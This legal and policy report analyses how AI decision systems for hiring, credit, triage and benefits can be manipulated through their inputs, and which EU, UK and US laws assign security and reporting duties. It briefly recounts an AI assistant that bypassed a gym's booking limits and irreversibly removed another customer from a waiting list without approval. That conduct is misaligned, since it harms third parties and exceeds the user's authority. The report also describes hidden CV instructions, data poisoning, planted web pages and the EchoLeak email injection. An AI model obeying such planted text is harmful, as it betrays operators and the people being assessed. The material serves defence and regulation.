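# Liability, security duties and procurement rules for AI decision systems that can be manipulated through their inputs

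## How an input can steer an AI decision, and who stands to lose

AI systems make or prepare decisions about people. They score loan applicants for banks, rank CVs for employers, sort patients by urgency for hospitals, and pick out claims for benefits agencies to check more closely. Some are statistical models that use a fixed list of numbers, such as income and missed payments. Others use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to process free text such as a CV, a doctor's letter or a claimant's account of an illness.

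AI decision systems all depend on material that other people supply, and those people often have a stake in the outcome. An adversarial input is an input crafted to make an AI system produce an output its operator did not intend. Manipulability is how far such inputs can steer a system's outputs. A person can submit an adversarial input without breaking into the system. For example, a job applicant can manipulate a CV screener through the same upload button that every other applicant uses.

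### Four ways to steer a system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen, and often slightly altered, so that a trained model misclassifies it. A hospital might, for example, let patients send in photographs of moles and use a model to sort them into urgent and routine. The model has learned statistical patterns in pixels that do not exactly match what a dermatologist looks at, so changes too faint for a person to notice can change how it sorts a picture.

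Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data that a developer trains a model on, or the documents that a system looks things up in, so that later outputs are skewed. Suppose a lender retrains its scoring model every year on how past customers repaid. A group of people could take out many small loans that share some otherwise meaningless trait and repay them promptly. After retraining, the model would treat the trait as a sign of reliability, and the group could apply for large loans with the same trait. The bad decision may come a year after the poisoning, and the application that wins the money may contain nothing odd.

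Prompt injection works only on language models. The manipulator places text in what the model reads, and the model follows that text instead of its operator's instructions. In the direct form, the manipulator types the text into the system. For example, if a benefits agency uses a chatbot to take claims and grade them by urgency, a claimant could write something that the model treats as a new instruction about grading. In the indirect form, the text sits in a document or web page that the system processes later. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a command in their CV for the model that scores it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

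Prompt injection gets most of the official attention. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still ranks it as the top risk for LLM applications, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports few incidents so far. The best count from live use comes from hiring, where *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injected text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 CVs.

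### Why nobody has fixed it

Older software had a problem that looks much the same, and engineers largely solved it. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form field, the website pastes it into a query, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and is now rare on websites.

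An LLM has no second channel of that sort. The developer writes an instruction to score the CV, adds the applicant's CV, and passes both to the model as a single text. The model processes that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the most likely next token from everything before it, repeating this until the answer is complete. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the model will treat one part of the text as an instruction and another as material to judge. Models usually follow the developer's instructions because training has made that the likely continuation, but it is not certain, and a manipulator writes text intended to make it less likely.

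Developers try to add the missing distinction afterwards by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking off the untrusted passage, or running a detector over it. David C accepts that such techniques can make an attack harder, but warns particularly against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" no one will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This judgement concerns current LLMs and does not rule out a better future design. CyberScoop noted that independent researchers and even some AI companies had been saying much the same, and Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative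 AI.

David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with wide powers that a person with fewer powers tricks into using them on that person's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its designers should expect the trick to work sometimes and limit the damage when it does. They can put conventional, rule-bound software between the model and any action, and log the model's inputs and outputs. They can also restrict the system, while it processes a stranger's text, to the powers that stranger would have. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for the job.

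Limiting what the system can do works better for an email assistant than for a CV screener. An assistant can summarise a stranger's message without being able to send money. A screener has to let the applicant's text affect the score, because the employer bought it to do that, and the harm comes from the score. For systems that decide about people, limiting the consequences probably requires checking claims against a source the applicant does not control, having a person review the decisions that matter most, and keeping a way to reverse bad ones.

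Later official guidance is consistent with this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with five other agencies, including the NCSC and two American ones, advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It uses "agent" to mean a system that plans and acts without continuous human intervention. The advice may not cover a tool that only gives a loan officer a score, but it would be hard to describe an agent that rejects borrowers on its own as low-risk.

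On 20 August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice on agents, with formal guidance still to come. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that it urged human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment). SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that it also told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and DIGIT quotes its warning "do not rely on prompting alone". The bluntest wording is in an Australian headline, iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) instead recommends "harness controls", meaning controls in the software around the model.

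What a lawsuit over an injection must prove depends on whether the law requires the company to remove the flaw or to limit its consequences. If the company must remove the flaw, one successful injection shows that it failed, and no one who runs an LLM over strangers' text can be confident of complying. Under a duty to limit the consequences, the same injection proves little by itself, and the dispute is about what the company did beforehand: whether it tested the system, how much authority it gave the model, and whether anyone was watching the logs.

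A vendor that promises in a contract to prevent prompt injection is promising something the security agencies think it cannot deliver. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". McNeil has a commercial interest in keeping expectations modest, but David C, who has nothing to sell, also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

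### Who is involved, and who loses

The *vendor* (called the "provider" in the EU AI Act) builds or sells the AI system. The *deployer* is the bank, employer, hospital or agency that uses the system to make or support decisions. The *manipulator* supplies the adversarial input. The *affected person* is anyone harmed by the manipulated output, including people who never dealt with the system. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a bank that builds its own scoring model is both vendor and deployer.

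Real supply chains are often longer. A company that sells CV-screening software may build it on another firm's language model, which adds another defendant and another contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the defensive work along this chain. It says developers of the underlying models have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection, while deployers can draw on established controls such as sandboxing, monitoring and giving an agent the least access it needs. This is a sensible enough division of the engineering work, but it does not settle who pays when an attack gets past both of them, and the developers' own association would not be a neutral source on that question.

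Applicants have the most obvious motive to manipulate an AI decision. When one of them succeeds, who loses depends on whether the thing they applied for is scarce. If an employer has one vacancy, the loser is a rival, perhaps the better candidate, who drops off the shortlist and will probably never learn why. A lender has no fixed number of loans to give out, so the lender itself loses money if it approves a loan it would otherwise have refused and the borrower defaults. If a benefits agency overpays a claimant, the loss comes out of public money.

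An outsider may also steer a decision against someone. Suppose a lender's system searches the web for background on applicants, and a former business partner of one applicant publishes a page written to make the model rate that applicant as a bad risk. The applicant, who had no part in this and never saw the page, receives a refusal that looks like any other. The lender also loses, but only a good customer. The applicant has the strongest moral claim of anyone in these disputes but some of the worst evidence, because they never handled the adversarial input.

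Some users steer a system and harm themselves. A patient might get a triage chatbot to rate chest pain as trivial, or to give medical advice that its operator had tried to block. A defendant will argue that the patient caused the injury. That argument has some force against someone who set out to defeat a safeguard, but less against a frightened patient who kept pushing for a reassuring answer and got one.

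### Manipulation, error and honest tailoring

AI systems also go wrong when nobody manipulates them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list, a step that its user had not explicitly approved and that it could not undo. That customer is in much the same position as a job candidate who loses a place to a cheating rival. But because nobody manipulated the assistant, neither the company that built it nor the person who ran it can point to a wrongdoer whose deliberate act came between them and the harm.

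Before its August advice, the NCSC told organisations to plan separately for an agent that gets its task wrong, one that goes beyond its remit and one that somebody has manipulated (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). These can be hard to tell apart after the event. A wrong refusal looks the same whatever caused it, and only the input will show whether somebody crafted that input to cause the refusal. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Those logs may later be the only evidence of manipulation.

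Honest tailoring is not manipulation. For example, an applicant who has done "stakeholder management" for years under another name may rewrite a CV to use that phrase because the job advertisement does. The applicant chose the wording to get a better score, but the employer set up the system to find people with this skill, so the output is what the employer intended. Two tests distinguish honest tailoring from manipulation in most cases: whether the content is true, and whether a human reader would see the same content as the machine. The tailored CV passes both tests, while a list of skills the applicant does not have, written in white letters on a white page, fails both. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues built focus on whether text is visible, and then on whether the hiding looks deliberate or like a harmless formatting accident.

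Some cases pass one test and fail the other. An applicant who lists a real skill in invisible type is telling the truth, but has still given the machine something the recruiter cannot see, and it makes sense to treat that as manipulation. A visible lie about a degree would also deceive a human recruiter, and fraud law dealt with such lies long before anyone automated hiring. For numbers, it helps to ask whether the applicant changed what the score is meant to measure or only the measurement. Paying off a credit card before applying for a mortgage reduces the borrower's debts, while borrowing from a friend for a week raises the bank balance without making the borrower any richer.

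### Three sources of responsibility

A *regulatory duty* comes from a statute or a regulator's rules and binds an organisation whether or not it has promised anything. A public authority usually enforces it through orders and fines. Fines do not usually go to the person affected, though some statutes also let individuals sue.

*Contract* covers what the parties have promised each other. A vendor may promise to keep its system secure to some standard, and may also promise to cover the deployer's loss (an indemnity). The displaced job candidate is not a party to that contract and usually cannot enforce it.

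*Tort*, the law of civil wrongs, lets people claim against someone with whom they have no contract. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. An affected person's claim in tort may fail because a lost job or a refused loan is usually pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and courts often refuse to compensate it. The defendant can also argue that the manipulator's conduct was an intervening act, which breaks the legal chain between the defendant's fault and the harm.

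Lawyers who advise companies do not yet claim to know which source of liability will matter most. In *Prompt Injection*, an article for the American law firm Foley & Lardner, Millendorf (2026) wrote that liability for failing to test a language model against prompt injection attacks might arise from negligence, product liability or laws not yet introduced. Millendorf cited no decided case for any of the three.

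## Whether general cybersecurity law covers manipulation without a break-in

Legislators wrote most general cybersecurity law with intruders and stolen data in mind, and a manipulated CV involves neither. Suppose an employer's screening system reads each CV and gives the candidate a score out of 100. One applicant uploads a CV containing hidden instructions through the ordinary upload page and gets 90, where the same CV without them would have got 60. (Whether the applicant has committed a computer crime is a separate question.)

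Security law can require the employer to secure the system and to report incidents. These duties often have different triggers, so an employer may have to guard against hidden instructions without having to report it when those instructions manipulate the system.

### The GDPR's duty to secure a scoring system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers nearly every system that scores people, because a score attached to a named person is personal data. The UK kept the same security rules in its own version after leaving the EU. These rules bind the controller, which decides why and how to use the data and is normally the deployer. The detailed security duty also binds any processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A vendor that hosts the software is often a processor.

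Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires "appropriate security" for personal data, including protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing". If hidden text in a CV manipulates an employer's AI screening system, the employer can argue that it authorised the processing because it wanted the system to read and score the CV. The counterargument is that the employer authorised scoring by its own criteria, and the hidden text replaced them with the applicant's. The wording alone allows either reading.

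Article 32 fits the case more easily. The measures it lists include the ability to ensure the "integrity, availability and resilience of processing systems and services". This covers the system as well as the data in it, and a scoring system has little integrity in the ordinary sense if any applicant can give it new instructions. Article 32 also measures risk by the effect on people's "rights and freedoms", so an employer that could tolerate a few bad shortlists still has to consider the candidates left off them.

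Article 32 does not require perfect security, since the controller may take the state of the art and the cost into account. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency and held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the court held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, and that it does not escape paying compensation merely because a third party caused the damage. If courts treat hidden instructions the same way, an employer that never tested its screener against them will have little evidence that its measures were appropriate.

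The GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss as well as distress, so a rejected candidate may avoid the rule in tort against recovering pure economic loss. The candidate would still have to show that the employer broke the GDPR and that the breach caused them loss, which would be very small if they would not have got the job anyway.

### Whether a changed score is a data breach

The duty to report depends on the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12) of the GDPR. *Personal data breaches*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, repeats that definition as a "breach of security" that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be deliberate or accidental. For the hidden-instruction CV, both "alteration" and "breach of security" are open to dispute.

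In a summary for organisations, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, uses the term "integrity breach" for an unauthorised or accidental alteration. If the applicant had got into the database and changed a stored 60 to a 90, that would plainly be an integrity breach. But in this case the system produced only one score, which was wrong from the start, and the employer's lawyer will argue that there was no existing record to alter.

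That argument is weaker when a system scores the same people repeatedly. Suppose a lender re-rates its customers every month, and an outsider plants a web page that lowers one customer's score from 700 to 500. The new score replaces an accurate one, which is naturally described as an "alteration". The definition may well make the customer's right to be told about the manipulation depend on whether the lender had scored them before, which would be odd.

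Lawyers also differ over what counts as a breach of security. Helbing, in the legal commentary *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, says that unlawful processing without a security incident falls outside the definition. On that view, a manipulated score might break the GDPR's separate rule that personal data must be accurate, yet give the employer nothing to report. *AI in Business Operations*, an article by the law firm eh.at, says that not every successful jailbreak (an input that gets past an AI system's safeguards) is a data protection incident, but that one which alters personal data without authorisation may be. The two positions overlap, because Helbing also counts attacks on the integrity of data and treats the form of the incident as irrelevant. The remaining question is whether overriding a model's instructions is itself a security incident.

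The official guidance does not resolve this doubt. The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 correctly state that some security incidents are not personal data breaches, but this does not help to classify this one. Freshfields' *What kind of data breaches are relevant under the GDPR* criticised an earlier set of guidelines on similar grounds, and added that the company bears the burden of proving that an incident fell outside the definition. An employer that decides not to report should therefore record its reasons.

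If the changed score is a breach, the controller normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* lists discrimination and financial loss among the possible harms, and a manipulated score could plausibly cause either.

In the CV case, though, the warning might go to the applicant who cheated, because it was their score that changed. A rival who scored 75 still has 75 and has only fallen from first place to second. The rival could argue that a stored ranking is personal data about everyone in it, so the hidden text altered the rival's data too. The lender's customer is in a better position, because the altered score is their own. A notice may also be the only way they learn of the planted page.

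### NIS2 and the integrity of services

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) protects important services, whether or not they involve personal data. It takes effect through national laws and generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, including banking, healthcare, cloud computing and central government.

Recruitment is not a listed sector, so a supermarket chain that screens CVs may fall outside NIS2. A bank that screens CVs is covered, because its security duty extends to the systems it uses for its own operations. A company that hosts the screening software for others may also be covered as a cloud provider. A benefits agency counts as a public administration body only if it has the power to make decisions affecting rights in the cross-border movement of people, goods, services or capital, and some may lack that power. Local authorities are covered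 only where a member state chooses to include them.

NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that network and information systems provide. The definition does not mention access or intrusion. A hidden instruction that moves a score from 60 to 90 seems to compromise the integrity of the scoring service, even if it does not alter a stored record. This definition fits the case better than the other European definitions do.

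Covered organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against such incidents, including incident handling, supplier security and checks on whether the measures work. They must also consider the weaknesses specific to each direct supplier. A hospital that buys a triage tool built on a language model would therefore have to ask its vendor about prompt injection. Senior management must approve the measures, and national law must allow managers to be held liable for breaches of the duty.

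The reporting duty is much narrower. It applies only to a "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must then send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. One cheating job applicant will rarely meet this test, but a reusable trick that lets hundreds of borrowers obtain loans might. For banks, however, the EU's financial resilience regulation, DORA, largely replaces these NIS2 duties. If a filter catches the hidden text, the organisation may report the "near miss" voluntarily.

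### The Cyber Resilience Act and its gaps

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places its main duties on manufacturers. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market that connect to a device or network. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and design and maintenance duties start on 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before the later date are exempt from the design and maintenance duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties already apply to them.

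Many AI decision systems will fall outside the CRA. It covers a cloud service only if the service is part of a product, the manufacturer is responsible for it, and the product needs it to work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that an AI agent supplied purely as a web service may be outside the CRA's scope. A CV screener that recruiters open in a browser is probably outside it too. The same screener could be covered if the vendor sold it as a program to install, even if the program sent each CV to the vendor's servers. The CRA also excludes products regulated as medical devices, which include much hospital triage software. It doesn't cover a model that a bank builds only for itself, because the bank has not put a product on the market.

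The CRA's wording fits prompt injection well for the software it covers. A product must protect data and "commands" against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". The user here is the employer, which did not authorise an applicant to change how the system scores CVs. A vendor could reply that the CV left the employer's command unchanged and only added another, but that defence is weak if the model followed the applicant's command.

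The CRA also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Applied literally, this could keep any language model that reads strangers' documents off the market, given the NCSC's doubt that prompt injection will ever be properly mitigated. But each requirement applies only "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. When a requirement does not suit the product, the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) also allow the manufacturer to handle the risk by other means, such as warning users or limiting the product to trusted environments. A CV screener limited to trusted documents would be useless, so its vendor would have to rely more on warnings and on the CRA's requirements to reduce the impact of incidents and record relevant activity.

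Article 12 of the CRA connects it to the EU AI Act, which has its own cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A high-risk product that meets the CRA's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. Nannini and colleagues describe this as substitution, but the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness still apply separately.

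According to a recital, the risk assessment for such a product should consider "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, behaviour or performance", with data poisoning and adversarial attacks given as examples. This is good evidence that legislators had manipulation in mind. An applicant has permission to submit a CV but not to alter how the system behaves, which answers a vendor's possible objection that the applicant is an authorised user of the upload page.

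The duty to report is less certain to apply. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The recitals describe this as a security breach resulting from a flaw, and use weak authentication as an example, so the duty again depends on what counts as a breach. If manipulation through inputs counts, vendors of installed screening software may already have vulnerabilities to report, because Zhang and colleagues found injected text in real CVs, although its presence does not prove that it changed a score.

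Where the duty applies, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. The employer would therefore learn of the flaw, but the CRA does not require anyone to tell the rival candidate.

### EchoLeak and the duty to fix

The security industry already records prompt injection flaws in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the same public catalogue it uses for other software vulnerabilities. One entry, CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025), a security research team called Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the model. When the recipient asked Copilot a routine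 question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data through a link to the attacker's server.

According to the public record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft itself assigned the CVE number and classed the flaw as a form of "injection", the family that includes SQL injection. In an assessment added on 14 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed no known exploitation but rated the attack as automatable and its technical impact as "total".

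NIS2 and the CRA both define a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a flaw can qualify without a CVE number. A CVE entry does not create a legal duty, but it is useful as evidence because it shows when the flaw became public and makes it harder for a vendor to argue that prompt injection is a quirk of language models rather than a security problem.

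Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public announcement, and customers did not need to do anything, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). But the fix closed only one route for prompt injection. Willison called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A duty to fix known vulnerabilities can therefore require a vendor to close each route as researchers find it, while the underlying weakness remains.

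EchoLeak is also only a partial precedent for a manipulated score, because it was a data leak. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page in a vulnerability-tracking service, gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 (The Hacker News reported 9.3), with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The CV with hidden instructions instead changes the result without disclosing anything. The page also lists the affected software as exclusively a hosted service. A web-only CV screener with a comparable flaw would more likely fall under NIS2's duty to handle vulnerabilities than under the CRA's stricter duty to remedy them.

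### Reasonable security in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used this power against companies with poor data security.

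The leading case, against the Wyndham hotel group, involved three ordinary break-ins. Hackers entered the company's computer systems in 2008 and 2009 and, according to the FTC, took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity. It lost in 2015, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that inadequate security could be an unfair practice. The court also held that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if a criminal caused it more directly. That holding helps anyone trying to hold an employer or vendor responsible for what a manipulator did. A company would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable after years of public warnings.

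The FTC's unfairness test does not require a break-in. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, leading staff to confront innocent customers. The complaint was about wrong outputs, including those from poor-quality images, and did not depend on hacking. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the theory. Still, the theory would need little extension to cover a system that wrongly rejects people because of text planted in its inputs.

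In the CV case, the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury, which is easier to show for a group of displaced applicants than for one. It would also have to treat job applicants as consumers, a term that fits borrowers better. The applicants could hardly have avoided the harm, since they never saw the rival's CV. The FTC would then have to compare that harm with the cost of precautions, and checking for invisible text is fairly cheap.

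An FTC order would need to specify what the company must do. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court struck down an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it demanded reasonable security without stating clearly what that required. Section 5 also leaves out many deployers, since it generally gives the FTC no power over banks, government agencies or true non-profits, which include many American hospitals. The FTC can pursue a commercial vendor that sells to them, and could do so for deception if the vendor had advertised its product as immune to prompt injection.

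Section 5 contains no general duty to report incidents. State breach-notification laws require reporting, but typically only when someone acquires or accesses certain kinds of personal information without authorisation. A hidden instruction that only raises a score would not normally trigger these laws. Financial and health companies have further duties under the Safeguards Rule and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

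### Whether existing duties are enough

Two data protection authorities have supported the view that existing law already applies. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's authority, the AEPD, adopted what it calls the "rule of 2" in early 2026. Under this rule, an AI agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. An agent that reads CVs, searches personnel records and rejects applicants by itself would do all three. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that an organisation deploying highly autonomous agents remains fully accountable for the risks.

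The Spanish rule grew out of Willison's explanation of how prompt injection leads to data theft, in which the final element was the ability to send information out. In October 2025, Meta broadened that element to cover any change the agent makes. The AEPD then applied the idea to decisions about individuals under the GDPR, making it a regulator's test for manipulated outcomes. But the test concerns agents, and a tool that only gives a recruiter a score to consider could pass it.

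SQL injection also suggests that manipulation through normal inputs can be a security problem, since it arrives through an ordinary form field and nobody doubts that it is one. The best reply is that SQL injection gives a visitor control over a database that they were never supposed to have, whereas a job applicant is supposed to influence their own score. A false degree on a CV also produces a wrong score through the normal channel, and nobody would report that as a cyber incident.

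A workable test is whether the input changed the instructions that the system followed or only the facts that it judged. Security law would then cover hidden commands but not the false degree. The test does not settle cases such as a photograph altered to fool a triage model, which contains no instructions but, unlike a false statement, exploits a flaw in the model. The CRA expressly mentions adversarial attacks, which is a reason to treat the photograph as a security matter too.

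The stronger objection is practical, because Nannini and colleagues found that the general technical standards planned for the CRA cover matters such as authentication and encryption, but not prompt injection or data poisoning. None of the 41 standards in the programme is specifically for AI systems, and the group drafting the standard for web browsers had agreed to leave out browsers with AI agents. A vendor could therefore follow the general standards and still sell a screener that hidden text can manipulate.

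This leaves the vendor and the regulator without an agreed measure of what satisfies the CRA's own requirements, which the vendor must still meet. Most of the general technical standards are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the CRA's main duties begin.

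## The EU AI Act's security duty and the standards that give it content

General cybersecurity law covers a manipulated score only if a court reads phrases such as "breach of security" broadly, but Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks on their training data and attacks through their inputs. This duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the technical standard meant to specify what it requires was still a draft in late 2026.

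### What Article 15(5) requires

A high-risk AI system must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to change its use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training
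- adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model commit a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data from a model
- model flaws

Prompt injection is not on the Act's list. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The nearest entry is adversarial examples. If hidden text in a CV makes a model give a candidate 90 instead of 60, the model has made a mistake, because the employer bought it to score candidates on their merits. A vendor could still argue that the model made no mistake because it is meant to follow instructions. "Model flaws" may also cover prompt injection, given the NCSC's view that the weakness lies in how language models process text.

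The words "where appropriate" let a vendor leave out measures that its system does not need. For example, a credit model that reads only twenty numbers needs no defence against injected instructions. It is less clear whether a vendor may leave out a measure because it costs too much or makes the system less accurate on inputs that nobody has manipulated. The Act sets no numerical limit on how many attacks may succeed. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

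*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches Article 15(5) to what researchers call adversarial robustness, and Article 15(4), which deals with errors and faults, to robustness against accidental disturbances. Researchers measure adversarial robustness against an attacker with stated limits, for example one who may change each pixel of a photograph by at most a small fixed amount. Article 15(5) sets no such limits, so somebody has to choose them before anyone can test for compliance.

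The duty applies to the whole system, not just the model inside it, as the Commission's research centre stressed in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). A vendor whose language model remains open to injection might therefore still comply through controls around the model, such as checking a CV's claims against another source. The centre also warned that some AI techniques may not be ready for high-risk uses unless developers deal with their security limits.

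Article 15(5) binds the vendor, including a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use. A company that supplies a language model does not take on the duty merely because another firm builds a CV screener with it, but it must help that firm to comply. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and made the supplier's obligation to help enforceable by fines.

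A vendor that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The Act gives a displaced candidate no share of the fine and no right to compensation, although a breach may help prove that a product was defective under liability law.

### Which decision systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include triaging emergency patients, evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list also covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

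A system is exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or economic situation. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might therefore be exempt, but one that ranks the candidates will not be.

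The credit entry has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If a lender uses one AI system to score applicants and a separate one to check their documents for tampering, the checking tool falls outside the credit entry, so Article 15(5) may not require its vendor to secure it. Yet an applicant who can get altered documents past the checking tool may not need to manipulate the scoring model.

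Medical devices can qualify as high-risk under a separate rule, Article 6(1). It covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, if the product falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I includes the EU's regulation on medical devices, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A system that sorts photographs of moles can therefore be high-risk even if it is not used on emergency patients.

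### The new dates and the systems that escape them

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. One reason the legislators gave was that the technical standards were late.

Emergency triage software can fall under both routes, as a medical device and as an Annex III use. The Omnibus makes the vendor of such software follow the assessment procedure in the device law, but its provision on dates has no special rule for software that falls under both. Read literally, that provision requires the software to comply from December 2027, because it is an Annex III use even if it is also a medical device.

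Many older systems will not have to comply even then. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. A recital to the Omnibus extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. A vendor could launch a CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without having to meet the security duty in Article 15(5). The exemption also frees employers that use the screener from their own duties as deployers.

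How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model inside a screener probably would count, but a routine patch probably would not. A vendor that redesigns an old screener to resist hidden instructions could therefore bring it under the full set of duties, which gives vendors a reason to leave old screeners alone. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

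### Whether the Omnibus changed the rules for medical devices

The Omnibus delayed the duties for AI medical devices but did not remove them. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products covered by Section B, where legislators are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws instead.

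The European Parliament and Council moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements into the sectoral laws, but the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed. Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess medical devices, confirmed in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements "remain directly applicable".

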